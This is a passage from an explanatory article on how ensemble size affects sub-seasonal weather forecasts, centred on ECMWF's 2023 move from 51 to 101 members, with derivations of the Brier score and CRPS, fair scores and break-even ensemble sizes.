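# Ensemble size in sub-seasonal weather forecasting and ECMWF's move from 51 to 101 members

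## What a sub-seasonal ensemble is and what its members are for

A sub-seasonal forecast predicts average weather about two to six weeks ahead. It might predict, for example, whether the third week from now will be warmer than usual in southern Spain or wetter than usual in Kenya. Its range falls between that of the ordinary weather forecast, which reaches about two weeks ahead, and that of the seasonal outlook, which covers months. Forecast centres make these forecasts by running a computer model of the atmosphere, ocean and land many times from slightly different starting states and counting how many runs produce each outcome. The set of runs is an ensemble, and each run is a member. The number of members in one forecast is the ensemble size, M.

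The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, has run ensembles operationally since 1992. On 27 June 2023 it expanded its sub-seasonal ensemble from 51 members run twice a week to 101 run every day. The value of the extra fifty depends on what each member contributes, which in turn depends on how little of the weather anyone can predict three weeks ahead.

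### Why the forecast is a probability

Every forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere that combines observations with a short earlier forecast. The analysis always contains errors, which grow during the forecast. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested how far ahead the weather could be predicted from a nearly perfect analysis. They ran ten-member ensembles of ECMWF's global model for 20 days from six start dates in December 2015 and June 2016. In one set of ensembles the starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty in ECMWF's analyses, and in the other by a tenth of that.

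Even runs that started from nearly identical states produced very different maps by day 15. The unperturbed run from 24 December missed a cold surge that hit northern Europe in January. Another run, from almost the same starting state, had slightly mild weather there and extreme cold over most of the United States. Each member looked much like a random pick from past weather for the time of year. Zhang and colleagues put the current limit for useful day-by-day forecasts in the middle latitudes at around 10 days, and estimated that making the starting states ten times more accurate would add up to five days.

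A single model map for day 20 carries very little information about the weather that day. Slowly changing parts of the climate system still provide some information, but it only shifts the probabilities of different outcomes. In *AIFS-SUBS*, a paper on ECMWF's first machine-learning model for the sub-seasonal range, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) note that forecasters call this range the "predictability desert" because the starting state of the atmosphere has lost most of its influence and the slow influences that drive seasonal forecasts are not yet strong.

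The best-known slow influence at this range is the Madden-Julian Oscillation (MJO), a region of heavy tropical cloud and rain that travels eastward along the equator over 30 to 60 days. *Windows of Opportunity for Skillful Forecasts Subseasonal to Seasonal and Beyond*, by Mariotti, Baggett and colleagues, describes how heat released in the rain sets off large atmospheric waves that travel towards the poles and affect mid-latitude weather one to two weeks later. Another slow influence is the stratospheric polar vortex, the ring of westerly winds high above the winter pole. About every second winter, the northern vortex breaks down and the stratosphere warms within a few days. The disturbance then descends and shifts the jet stream for weeks to months, which makes cold more likely over Eurasia and the eastern United States.

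The ocean and the land are also sources of predictability. During El Niño, unusually warm water in the eastern tropical Pacific shifts the tropical rain belts for months, with effects far away. Dry soil or deep snow can keep air temperatures away from normal for weeks, but only where the atmosphere responds to the surface and the surface anomaly is large and persistent. In the simulations in *Quantifying Sources of Subseasonal Prediction Skill in CESM2 Within a Perfect Modeling Framework* (2026), the starting state of the land is the main source of predictability over land beyond week four, followed by the ocean. A perfect-model study uses the model in place of the real world, so this ranking holds only as far as the model represents soil and snow correctly.

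These "sources" of predictability are themselves among the things a sub-seasonal forecast has to predict, as Chidong Zhang (2024) points out in *Sources of MJO and S2S Predictability*. A breakdown of the polar vortex helps forecasters a great deal once it has happened, but according to Mariotti and colleagues the breakdown itself can be predicted only 10 to 20 days ahead. Skill in weeks 3 and 4 therefore varies. Forecasts are worth acting on when the MJO is active or the vortex is disturbed, but for long stretches the best available forecast is close to the usual odds for the season.

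The same weakness explains why forecasters work with weekly averages. In the National Academies' *Next Generation Earth System Prediction* (2016), a report from the US scientific academies, the variance of temperature or rainfall splits into two parts:

total variance = signal variance + noise variance

The signal is the part that the slow influences control, and the noise is passing weather. Averaging over a week removes much of the noise and leaves most of the signal. If each day's noise were independent of the next, a seven-day mean would have a seventh of the noise variance of a single day. The actual reduction is smaller because weather persists from one day to the next, but it is enough to make a weekly mean worth forecasting even when a single day is not.

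### How the members come to differ

The control member of ECMWF's ensemble starts from the unperturbed analysis and runs with the standard model. The other 100 members are perturbed, and ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes how. The IFS (Integrated Forecasting System) is ECMWF's physics-based forecast model.

The first method is to repeat the analysis 50 times, each time varying the model and adding random noise to the observations in line with their known errors. ECMWF also perturbs soil moisture, sea-surface temperature and sea ice. The differences among the 50 results give a fair idea of how wrong any one analysis may be.

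The model's state has around a billion dimensions, and a hundred members can sample very few of them. If the perturbations missed the directions in which errors grow fastest, the members would stay too close together and the forecast would look more certain than it was. ECMWF therefore adds a second kind of perturbation, built from singular vectors, which are the patterns of disturbance that grow most over the first 48 hours. It computes the leading 50 for each hemisphere outside the tropics, plus a few around tropical cyclones, and gives each member its own random mixture.

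The forecast model is also a source of uncertainty. Thunderstorms, clouds and turbulence are smaller than its grid boxes, which are about 36 km across in the sub-seasonal ensemble, so the model represents them with simplified formulas. ECMWF randomly varies 27 uncertain elements in those formulas while the forecast runs. Each element varies in broad patterns, some about 1,000 km in scale that last for days and others about 3,000 km that last for weeks.

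The perturbed members are therefore exchangeable, or nearly so: their joint statistics do not depend on their order, and none is a better guess than any other. The control is different because it starts from the centre of the distribution rather than from a random point in it. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (Roberts and Vitart, 2024) therefore leaves it out of its statistics. For a simple count of members in week 3, including the control makes little difference because it is only one run in 51 or 101.

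### From members to a forecast

To make a hundred runs usable, ECMWF first averages each member over a calendar week. It uses Monday-to-Sunday weeks so that users can compare successive forecasts for the same week. The days covered by "week 3" therefore depend on when the forecast is made. The ECMWF user guide page *Sub-seasonal forecast* lists them as days 15 to 21 for a forecast made on a Monday and days 21 to 27 for one made on a Tuesday.

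Each member's forecast is then compared with climatology, the spread of weather that a place gets at a given time of year, taken over many years. Over several weeks a model drifts towards its own climate, which may be a degree too warm or somewhat too wet, so comparing its forecasts with observed climatology would mix up the drift with the forecast weather. ECMWF measures the drift with reforecasts, which are forecasts for past dates made with the current model. According to ECMWF's *Creation of SUBS-M-Climate*, each real-time forecast is matched with reforecasts from five neighbouring calendar dates in each of the past 20 years, with 11 members apiece, which makes 1,100 values. A member's anomaly is its weekly mean minus the average of those values.

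The ensemble-mean anomaly, which most of the coloured maps show, is the average of all the members' anomalies. For a tercile probability, ECMWF splits the model climatology into three equally likely parts and counts the members that fall in the top (or bottom) third. If 45 of 101 members fall in the warmest third, the forecast gives a 45% chance of a warm week, compared with the usual 33%. The probability of an event is likewise the share of members in which it occurs. For example, *The next extended-range configuration for IFS Cycle 48r1* (Vitart, Balmaseda and colleagues, 2022) includes maps of the chance that a tropical cyclone will pass within 300 km during week 4.

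The ensemble mean can mislead on its own because it does not show the spread, which is the standard deviation of the members around their mean. *Getting the most out of ECMWF sub-seasonal forecasts* (Hewson, 2025) compares two places in the temperature forecast of 14 August 2025 for the first week of September. At both Catania in Sicily and a point in the Atlantic, the middle of the ensemble was close to normal. At Catania the members were as scattered as the climatology, so the forecast contained no signal, whereas over the Atlantic they lay close together, which made it a fairly confident forecast of normal temperatures. (Hewson's maps use a related measure, the gap between the 10% and 90% points.) As the lead time grows, anomalies usually shrink and the spread widens towards that of climatology, until the forecast adds no information beyond it.

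How far such probabilities can be trusted depends on the ensemble's reliability. In a reliable ensemble, the observed weather is statistically indistinguishable from one more member. Forecasters can test for this over many cases by checking whether events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time, and whether the ensemble's spread matches the typical error of its mean, after a small correction for ensemble size. Roberts and Vitart stress that an ensemble can pass such checks on average and still fail in particular situations.

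A forecast can be reliable without being useful. In a steady climate, a forecaster who gives a 33% chance of a warm week every week will be reliable, but the forecasts won't help anyone tell which weeks are more likely to be warm. Skill is the improvement over a reference forecast of this kind, usually climatology. A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative score is worse. A simple formula describes how ensemble size affects the usual scores.

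### Three ways to be wrong

Suppose that, given everything the model and its starting states contain, the true chance of a warm week is 40%. An ensemble cannot show that number directly. Each member comes out warm or not warm, like a toss of a loaded coin, and the forecast is the share that came out warm. If the members are exchangeable and independent, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/M), with p = 0.4

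This works out at about 15 percentage points for 11 members, 7 for 51 and 5 for 101. An 11-member ensemble will often give a figure as low as 27% or as high as 55% just because it is small. It cannot forecast exactly 40%, since four warm members make 36% and five make 45%. Leutbecher, in *How many ensemble members are desirable?*, showed the same sampling variation in whole distributions. He drew 16 ensembles of each of several sizes from a known distribution, plotted the estimates side by side, and judged the differences "not negligible" at the sizes that forecast centres use.

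This kind of sampling error shrinks slowly as M grows. Going from 51 to 101 members cuts it by about 29%, and halving it takes four times as many members.

Adding members does not correct a fault in the model. Suppose a model misrepresents the MJO and therefore gives a warm week a 50% chance when the real chance is 40%. With more members, the forecast probability will tend to be closer to 50%. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the forecast probability with and without such a fault, calculated from the same formula.

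| Ensemble size M | Sound model (points) | Model 10 points too warm (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 15 | 18 |
| 51 | 7 | 12 |
| 101 | 5 | 11 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10 |

Going from 51 to 101 members cuts the error from seven points to five with the sound model. With the faulty model, it cuts the error only from about twelve points to eleven, and further large reductions require a better model or a correction based on reforecasts. Badly chosen perturbations and errors in the analysis also cause error that more members cannot remove, because they distort the distribution that the members sample.

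Even with a sound model and unlimited members, predictability has a limit. If the true chance of a warm week is 40%, the forecast would be exactly 40%, and the week would still not be warm six times out of ten. The National Academies define predictability as an upper limit on how well anyone could forecast a phenomenon, and warn that researchers can only estimate it with imperfect models. For the MJO, their 2016 report gave estimates at least two to three weeks longer than forecast systems then achieved, which suggests that faulty models and poor starting states accounted for a good part of the apparent limit.

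The two-week figure for daily weather is also open to dispute. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report that found errors doubling every five days in an early global model. They adjusted the starting states of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, for dates throughout 2020 until its forecasts matched what had happened. Error at ten days fell by 86%, and in a subset of 61 cases the large-scale pressure pattern stayed usefully accurate for more than 27 days. Forecasters could not have made these adjustments at the time, because they required full knowledge of the later weather. The same starting states cut errors by at most 21% in a second model, so some of the adjustments probably also compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Still, far better starting states may exist. Finding them would move the 40% towards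 0 or 100, which adding members cannot do.

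## How average probability scores improve with ensemble size

Going from 51 to 101 members cuts the typical sampling error of a 40% forecast from seven percentage points to five. Forecasters measure the benefit by scoring many forecasts against the weather that followed and averaging the results. The average score of a reliable ensemble of M members is worse than that of an unlimited ensemble by a fraction 1/M, so each added member improves the score less than the one before. ECMWF's move from 51 to 101 members improves the average score by about 1%.

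### The Brier score

The Brier score applies to yes-or-no events. For a single forecast it is

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Forecasters average it over many cases, and lower is better.

Suppose that the true chance of a warm week is p. A forecaster who somehow knew p and issued it every time would still get an average score of p(1 − p), because the week itself could go either way. For p = 0.4 that is 0.24. An ensemble's forecast also misses p by its sampling error, which has a mean square of p(1 − p)/M. This error has nothing to do with how the week turns out, so the two parts add:

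expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)/M = (1 + 1/M) × p(1 − p)

For p = 0.4, the formula gives a score of 0.2400 for an unlimited ensemble, 0.2447 for 51 members and 0.2424 for 101. A seven-percentage-point error has little effect on the score because its square is only about 0.005, compared with the 0.24 that remains even with unlimited members.

Richardson (2001), in *Measures of skill and value of ensemble prediction systems*, derived this law for reliable ensembles with independent members. It holds for every value of p, so it also holds for the average over weeks in which p differs. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, extended it to the ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for a set of categories such as terciles.

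### The CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the same idea to a whole distribution. It is the squared error of the forecast probability that the week will be no warmer than u, integrated over all temperatures u. The score is in degrees, and it equals the absolute error when all the members forecast the same temperature.

A second way of writing the CRPS, the kernel form, makes the effect of ensemble size easier to see. Leutbecher (2017), in *Ensemble size*, a talk on the subject, used it as follows, with x₁ to x_M for the members and y for the observation:

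CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/2M²) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|

The first term is the average distance from a member to the observation. The second is half the average distance between members, and it rewards spread. Without it, an ensemble would get its best average score if every member were at the median of the distribution, with no uncertainty represented.

For example, suppose three members predict anomalies of 0, 1 and 3°C and the observed anomaly is 2°C. The members miss by 2, 1 and 1°C, an average of 1.33°C. The distances between members are 1, 2 and 3°C. The double sum counts each distance twice, so it totals 12°C over nine pairings. Half the average over those pairings is 0.67°C. The CRPS is therefore 1.33 − 0.67 = 0.67°C, after rounding.

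Now take the average over many forecasts, written E. If the members are exchangeable, each one has the same average distance to the observation, E|x − y|, and any two different members have the same average distance from each other, E|x − x′|. The double sum has M² terms, but M of them compare a member with itself and are always zero. That leaves M(M − 1) terms, so

expected CRPS = E|x − y| − ((M − 1)/2M) × E|x − x′|

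In an unlimited ensemble, (M − 1)/M becomes 1:

expected CRPS for unlimited M = E|x − y| − ½ E|x − x′|

The two lines differ by E|x − x′|/2M, which is the penalty for having only M members. The penalty comes entirely from the zeros, which make the members look less spread out than the distribution they are drawn from.

As Ferro, Richardson and Weigel point out, the CRPS penalty for having fewer members does not depend on the observations. A forecast centre can therefore estimate, before the weather occurs, how much adding members would improve its average CRPS, using forecasts it already has. The members must be exchangeable but need not be independent, so they can be correlated as long as every pair is equally correlated. Without exchangeability, no general law would hold, because nobody could know how an additional member would behave.

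One more assumption gives the law its simple form. In a reliable ensemble the observation behaves like one more member, so E|x − y| equals E|x − x′|. Putting this into the two formulas gives

expected CRPS = ((M + 1)/2M) × E|x − x′| = (1 + 1/M) × expected CRPS for unlimited M

Ensembles of 11, 51 and 101 members therefore score about 9%, 2% and 1% worse than an unlimited one. For a change from M₁ to M₂ members, Leutbecher gives the fractional improvement as

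(M₂ − M₁) / (M₂(M₁ + 1))

The average probability score improves by 6.5% from 11 to 51 members. From 51 to 101, it improves by 50/(101 × 52), or 0.95%, if the control counts as an ordinary member. Increasing the ensemble from 101 members to an unlimited number would improve the score by another 0.98%, so the fifty new members provide about half of the improvement that was still possible at 51.

These figures apply to scores averaged over the whole distribution. Scores for the far tails improve more. When a forecast has little skill, a 1% improvement in CRPS can also amount to much more than 1% of that skill.

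### Ensembles with too little spread

Real ensembles are often not quite reliable. Suppose the members lie too close together, so that the average distance between two of them is only 0.8 times the average distance from a member to the observation. Setting E|x − y| to 1 gives

expected CRPS = 0.6 + 0.4/M

This gives 0.6078 for 51 members and 0.6040 for 101, an improvement of 0.64% instead of 0.95%. The table compares the two cases, with all figures calculated from the formulas above.

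| | Reliable ensemble | Too little spread |
|---|---|---|
| 11 members, compared with unlimited | 9.1% worse | 6.1% worse |
| 51 members, compared with unlimited | 2.0% worse | 1.3% worse |
| 101 members, compared with unlimited | 1.0% worse | 0.7% worse |
| Gain from 51 to 101 members | 0.95% | 0.64% |

The right-hand column looks better only because it compares each ensemble with its own limit, and the narrow ensemble's limit is worse. The narrow ensemble's members are too similar, so adding another improves the score less. A biased model can produce the same ratio of 0.8, because bias increases the distance to the observation without increasing the spread among members. An ensemble with too much spread would gain more than 0.95%.

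If the members and the errors both follow normal distributions, a ratio of 0.8 means the spread is about 69% of what it should be. Correcting the spread at 51 members would improve the ensemble's CRPS by about 2.2%, more than three times the gain from going to 101 members. A centre with an ensemble this narrow would do better to fix the spread first, and a statistical correction may take very few resources.

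### Fair scores

The zeros in the double sum also suggest a way to remove the effect of ensemble size from the score. Averaging only over pairs of different members means dividing by M(M − 1) instead of M²:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|

The fair CRPS has an expected value of E|x − y| − ½ E|x − x′| for any ensemble of two or more members, which equals the expected CRPS of an unlimited ensemble. In the three-member example, the 12°C is now divided among six pairings and halved, so the credit for spread rises to 1.00°C and the fair CRPS is 0.33°C.

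The correction requires exchangeable members but not a reliable ensemble. Leutbecher and the statistician Sándor Baran, in *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024), credit Ferro with showing in 2014 that fair scores could do without reliability. A more general version, from the 2008 paper by Ferro and colleagues, estimates the score at any chosen size. A centre with M₁ members can predict its average CRPS with M₂ by subtracting

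((M₂ − M₁)/(2M₁M₂)) × the average distance between different members

ECMWF could thus have estimated its 101-member CRPS from 51-member forecasts without running a single extra member.

Fair scores also remove an incentive to make the ensemble spread too small. The raw CRPS gives a finite ensemble too little credit for its spread, so a forecast scores best when its members are slightly too close together. For normal distributions, the spread that gives the best expected raw score is about 16% too small with 11 members and 4% too small with 51. Tuning a forecast system on the raw score therefore tends to make it overconfident, and more so with a small ensemble.

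*Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (2026) deals with this problem in neural networks that correct ensemble forecasts. Training them on the adjusted CRPS avoids the bias only if the members are independent draws from the same distribution, because otherwise the adjusted score is not fair for a finite ensemble.

Fair scores are now common; Schloer and colleagues, for example, used the fair CRPS to evaluate ECMWF's machine-learning model at sub-seasonal lead times. The fair CRPS is a sensible choice for comparing two models, but it cannot show the benefit of adding members, because an 11-member and a 101-member version of the same ensemble have the same expected fair score.

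### A test with 200 members

In his article *Ensemble size*, Leutbecher (2019) compared the law with the behaviour of a real forecast model. He used 200-member IFS forecasts on a 29 km grid, run out to 15 days for 92 cases from June to August 2016. The set-up followed the operational ensemble of the time, but on a coarser grid.

Leutbecher's talk describes how he scored four variables: the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, which lies around 5.5 km up; temperature at 850 hPa, around 1.5 km up; and the west-to-east wind at 850 and 200 hPa. He scored each variable over two regions, the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere and those of the Southern. With 15 lead times, that made 120 results for each ensemble size, and he tested ensembles of 2, 4, 8, 20, 50, 100 and 200 members.

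For each result, Leutbecher divided the raw CRPS by the fair CRPS and plotted the ratio against 1 + 1/M. If the law held exactly, every point would lie on the diagonal. He reported that 50 members scored 2% worse than an unlimited ensemble and 200 members 0.5% worse, as the law predicts. In his newsletter article, he wrote that the convergence "holds reasonably well" even though one cannot assume perfect reliability.

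For any ensemble, it follows from simple algebra that the raw and fair CRPS differ by the average distance between members divided by 2M. Their ratio is 1 + 1/M only if the average distance between members matches the average distance from a member to the observation, so the plot tests only how closely the two distances match. The experiment showed that the IFS was close enough to reliable, for these variables and that season, for the simple law to be a good guide.

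The test also covers only the medium range, stopping at day 15, about where week 3 begins. It is limited to one season and four variables well above the ground, outside the tropics. Sub-seasonal users mostly want weekly averages of temperature and rainfall at the surface. No comparable test for weeks 3 to 6 seems to have been published.

*Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares ensembles of 10 and 200 members at sub-seasonal lead times, but for another purpose. The 10 members were ECMWF reforecasts, and the 200 were the study's own perturbed forecasts. Because the 200 members were not exchangeable, the study could not use the fair CRPS and replaced them with 10 of their quantiles. Ten evenly spaced quantiles describe a distribution better than ten random draws from it, so the comparison probably still favoured the larger ensemble. It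 also does not measure how scores converge as ensemble size increases.

The case for using the law in weeks 3 to 6 therefore rests on its derivation, which does not depend on the lead time or on whether x is a temperature at noon or a weekly average. If the members are exchangeable and the weekly averages are reliable, the gain from 51 to 101 members is 0.95% in those weeks too. If the averages are unreliable, the gain depends on the actual ratio of the two distances, which a centre can measure from its reforecasts.

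### Why ECMWF chose 50 members

Early estimates of a sufficient ensemble size were much lower because they concerned the ensemble mean, which can be good enough with 10 members even when a probability based on the same 10 is very rough. The rule that a good ensemble mean needs at least about 10 members comes from a 1974 paper by C. E. Leith, according to Buizza (2018) in *Introduction to the special issue on "25 years of ensemble forecasting"*. The mean squared error of a reliable ensemble's mean also follows the 1 + 1/M law, so with 10 members the typical (root-mean-square) error is within 5% of its limit.

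*Impact of ensemble size on ensemble prediction* (Buizza and Palmer, 1998) tested a wider range of measures. It compared ECMWF ensembles of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 members over 45 days, from 1 October to 15 November 1996, using the height of the 500 hPa surface. It also scored each ensemble against one of the 32 members, chosen at random, to see how well the ensemble would do if the model were perfect.

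The benefit of larger ensembles depended strongly on the measure. The error of the best member and the share of observations that fell outside the ensemble's whole range were among the most sensitive. This is expected even with a perfect model, because the observation should fall outside the range of a reliable ensemble of M members in 2/(M + 1) of cases, which is 22% for 8 members and 6% for 32. Some measures of the link between spread and error did not improve consistently. Buizza and Palmer expected further gains beyond 32 members but could not measure them in their experiment.

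Adding members also left less computer time for a finer grid. In *Impact of model resolution and ensemble size*, Buizza, Petroliagis and colleagues (1998) compared the two changes in 14 cases. The finer grid did better on most of their statistical tests, and more members did better on some. Overall performance was best when they used a finer grid and also increased the ensemble from 32 members to 50.

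In December 1996 ECMWF similarly made two changes at once, increasing the ensemble from 32 to 50 perturbed members and raising the model's resolution. *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF* (Buizza and Richardson, 2017) explains that any such choice is constrained because the forecast has to be ready in about an hour, and members, resolution and forecast length all use the same computer. Fifty was a compromise, and none of the experiments showed that the benefit stopped there.

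### The argument that 30 are enough

A year later, in the workshop paper *Evaluation of probabilistic prediction systems*, Talagrand, Vautard and Strauss (1997) made the case for stopping at about 30 members. Talagrand, Candille and Descamps (2007) returned to the test in *On Some Aspects of Validation of Probabilistic Prediction*. The test drew smaller random subsets from ECMWF's 50-member forecasts for January to April 1997 and scored the forecast probability of above-average temperature at 850 hPa between 30° and 70° north. The Brier skill score levelled off with fewer than 10 members for one-day forecasts and fewer than 30 for ten-day forecasts.

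This is consistent with the 1 + 1/M law. Talagrand and his colleagues used a formula of the same form, in which the skill score falls short of its limit by a constant divided by the ensemble size. The score for a one-day forecast levels off early because nearly all the members agree, which leaves little sampling error to remove. For a reliable ensemble, the law gives an improvement of only 1.3% in the Brier score between 30 and 50 members, which is hard to see on a graph. Both sides accepted the same curve but disagreed about whether the small gains at large ensemble sizes justified the extra computing.

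Talagrand, Candille and Descamps argued that going beyond 30 members was not useful. They wrote that no user would care whether the chance of rain was 132/200 or 133/200, and that an accuracy somewhere between 1/50 and 1/10 would do for all practical purposes. But a forecast's error can be much larger than the step between possible forecasts. A 200-member ensemble gives probabilities in steps of 0.5 percentage points, yet its forecast of 132/200 has a standard error of about 3.3 points. With 50 members, the standard error for the same chance is about 6.7 points. For an event with an even chance, a standard error of 1/10 requires 25 members and one of 1/50 requires 625. By this reading, their range of useful accuracy extends to ensembles far larger than 30 members.

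They also argued that nobody could check such fine probabilities. For an event that happens four times a year at one place, they estimated that testing the reliability of a 1-in-50 forecast would take at least 5 years, and a 1-in-200 forecast 20 years. By then the forecast system would have changed. This is a serious obstacle to verifying rare events, and they noted that pooling many places or using reforecasts only partly overcomes it. But it is a weaker argument against adding members, because more members reduce sampling error whether or not observations can confirm it.

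Talagrand and his colleagues were less definite in the slides for the same 2007 workshop. They noted that with 30 members and a true variance of 1, the estimated variance has a 95% chance of lying between 0.56 and 1.57, so accurate forecasts of variance need large ensembles. They also suggested that scores might level off only at larger ensemble sizes for forecasts of several variables at once, or for distributions with more than one peak.

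By 2017, ECMWF staff did not fully agree on the value of having more than 50 members. Buizza and Richardson wrote that going from about 10 members to 50 had a clear effect, and that further increases had a smaller effect on average but could still help with rare events. In a talk that September, Leutbecher concluded more bluntly that "50 members are too few" for operational forecasts.

### Machete and Smith's case against small ensembles

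Machete and Smith (2016), in *Demonstrating the value of larger ensembles in forecasting physical systems*, disputed the common claim that an even lower number, about 16 members, is enough. They thought that counting members in categories and applying the Brier score hid much of the value of a large ensemble. Instead, they turned each ensemble into a smooth probability curve, blended it with climatology, and used the logarithmic score, which is −log₂ of the forecast probability density at the value that occurred.

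The logarithmic score can be interpreted in terms of betting. Suppose two forecasters use the same model, but one has twice as many ensemble members. The forecaster with the smaller ensemble sets odds from its probabilities, and the other spreads all its capital over the possible outcomes according to its own probabilities. The difference between their average logarithmic scores determines how fast the second forecaster's capital grows.

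Machete and Smith first tried this on the Moore–Spiegel system, a chaotic system of three equations, with a perfect model and uncertain starting states. They made forecasts from about a thousand starting points with up to 128 members. Larger ensembles did better at every lead time and received more weight when blended with climatology. When the starting states were consistent with the system's dynamics, doubling the ensemble from 64 to 128 members still increased the return at the longer lead times by at least 2% per forecast, and a 2% gain every day would multiply the original stake by 1,377 in a year.

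The CRPS law gives an improvement of about 0.8% for a doubling from 64 to 128 members, so large ensembles look only somewhat more valuable under the logarithmic score. The large yearly figure comes from compounding, which assumes that users reinvest everything they own each day, and few users of a weather forecast do. The gain also depends on the shape of the distribution. In a simpler experiment with known distributions, doubling the ensemble gave a gain of at least 1% for a normal distribution and at least 2% for one with two peaks. Averaging over a week tends to smooth out separate peaks, so sub-seasonal temperature forecasts may be closer to the 1% case.

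Their second system was a real electronic circuit built to behave like the equations. They forecast its behaviour with an imperfect model fitted to its past voltages. At short lead times, the forecasts were still improving at 256 members, the largest size they tried. At longer lead times, adding members helped less because the members no longer represented the circuit well. The longest forecasts were only about as difficult as predicting the weather eight days ahead, so the experiment has no equivalent of week 3, when model error has had longer to build up.

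Switching to starting states that fitted both the recent observations and the model's dynamics improved the circuit forecasts' score much more than making the original ensemble 128 times larger. Machete and Smith recommended that designers of forecast systems measure the gain from adding members and compare it with what the same computing power could achieve elsewhere.

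## Why weak signals need more members

Moving from 51 to 101 members improves a reliable ensemble's CRPS by about 1% at every lead time. On day 5, when a forecast might score 60% better than climatology, a further 1% makes little difference. In week 4, it might score only 5% better, or less, so 1% is a substantial part of its advantage.

### The break-even ensemble size

Let s be the skill score that an unlimited ensemble would reach against climatology, and C the average CRPS of climatology itself. The unlimited ensemble then scores (1 − s)C. An ensemble of M members scores worse by the factor 1 + 1/M, so its skill score is

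1 − (1 + 1/M)(1 − s) = s − (1 − s)/M

This is above zero only if

M > (1 − s)/s

With fewer members, users would do better on average with climatology than with the raw forecast, even though the model has skill. The table shows skill scores calculated from the formula.

| Skill of an unlimited ensemble, s | Break-even size | 11 members | 51 members | 101 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | under 1 | 0.564 | 0.592 | 0.596 |
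| 0.05 | 19 | −0.036 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 0.02 | 49 | −0.069 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 99 | −0.080 | −0.009 | 0.000 |

Going from 51 to 101 members raises the skill score by less than 1% when s is 0.60 and by 29% when s is 0.05. When s is 0.02, a 51-member ensemble barely beats climatology, while a 101-member ensemble achieves about half of the available skill.

How soon a forecast's skill falls to such low values depends on what it predicts. Forecasts are commonly tested on the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), a large-scale pressure pattern that affects weather across Europe. In the 100-member IFS forecasts of Roberts and Vitart, the CRPS skill score fell to 0.4 after about 10 days for the NAO and about 25 days for the strength of the stratospheric polar vortex.

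A skilful forecast can score worse than climatology because climatology has no sampling noise. Suppose the true chance of a warm week typically differs from 33% by 10.5 percentage points, which gives s = 0.05 under the Brier score. A constant forecast of 33% is then typically off by 10.5 points, while an 11-member ensemble is typically off by 14. The ensemble's error falls to 10.5 points with 19 members, the break-even size, and to under 5 with 101.

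The formula assumes that the forecaster knows the climatological distribution exactly. As Ferro and colleagues explain, this is equivalent to having an unlimited ensemble of random past weather, so a forecast with M members starts at a disadvantage. Real climatologies come from limited records. If the reference consisted of 20 independent past years, its CRPS would be about 5% too high. A system with s = 0.05 would then need only 10 members to beat it, and a 51-member ensemble with no signal would appear to have a skill of 0.03.

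*Unbiased calculation, evaluation, and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) shows that common ways of calculating anomalies make even a perfectly reliable ensemble inconsistent with observations, because the forecast and observed climatologies have different sample sizes.

Some sub-seasonal forecasts are very close to break-even. *Deep learning for post-processing global probabilistic forecasts on sub-seasonal time scales* (2023) used the ranked probability skill score (RPSS) to evaluate forecasts over land in 2020. ECMWF's temperature forecasts at a 28-day lead time scored above zero, but by too little to see on the graph. If those forecasts were reliable, a score of about zero with 51 members implies s was about 0.019, and the score with 101 members would have been about 0.010.

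*QuantWeather* (2026) compared a new machine-learning model for rainfall in weeks 3 and 4 with ECMWF's ensemble and with FuXi-S2S, another machine-learning system. When the study cut both comparison ensembles from 51 members to 8, their skill scores became mostly negative. The formula gives negative skill with 8 members for any reliable system with s below 0.11. The new model kept positive skill with 8 members. It is designed to predict quantiles, so its forecasts may contain more information than a count of eight runs would.

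### Shrinking the forecast towards climatology

A forecast centre can remove the negative skill without running more members. Instead of issuing the raw forecast probability f, it can issue

c + w(f − c)

where c is the climatological probability and w is a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 gives climatology, so a forecast with the best weight can never do worse than climatology on average.

For the Brier score of a reliable ensemble, the best weight is the share of the variation in f that is signal rather than sampling noise. As fractions of climatology's Brier score, the signal variance is s and the noise variance is (1 − s)/M, so

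w = s/(s + (1 − s)/M)

The skill score after shrinking is s × w. The calculated values for s = 0.05 are:

| Ensemble size M | Best weight | Raw skill score | Skill score after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.37 | −0.036 | 0.018 |
| 51 | 0.73 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| 101 | 0.84 | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Shrinking helps small ensembles most, which weakens the argument for more members. With shrinking, going from 51 to 101 members raises skill by about 16% instead of 29%. But an 11-member ensemble still reaches only about a third of the available skill, because shrinking reduces the signal along with the noise.

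A forecast anomaly can need shrinking toward zero even when the model is not at fault. Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, generated 200,000 synthetic forecasts that were reliable by construction. Observed anomalies were still smaller on average than the means of 11 or 51 members, because part of a large ensemble-mean anomaly is due to chance.

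A centre has to estimate the weight from past forecasts, and the signal may be too weak to do this well. The best weight also varies, because the signal may be strong enough during an active MJO to justify a weight near 1, while in a quiet week the weight should be close to 0. A single average weight understates the signal in the forecasts that are most worth acting on.

### Debiased skill scores

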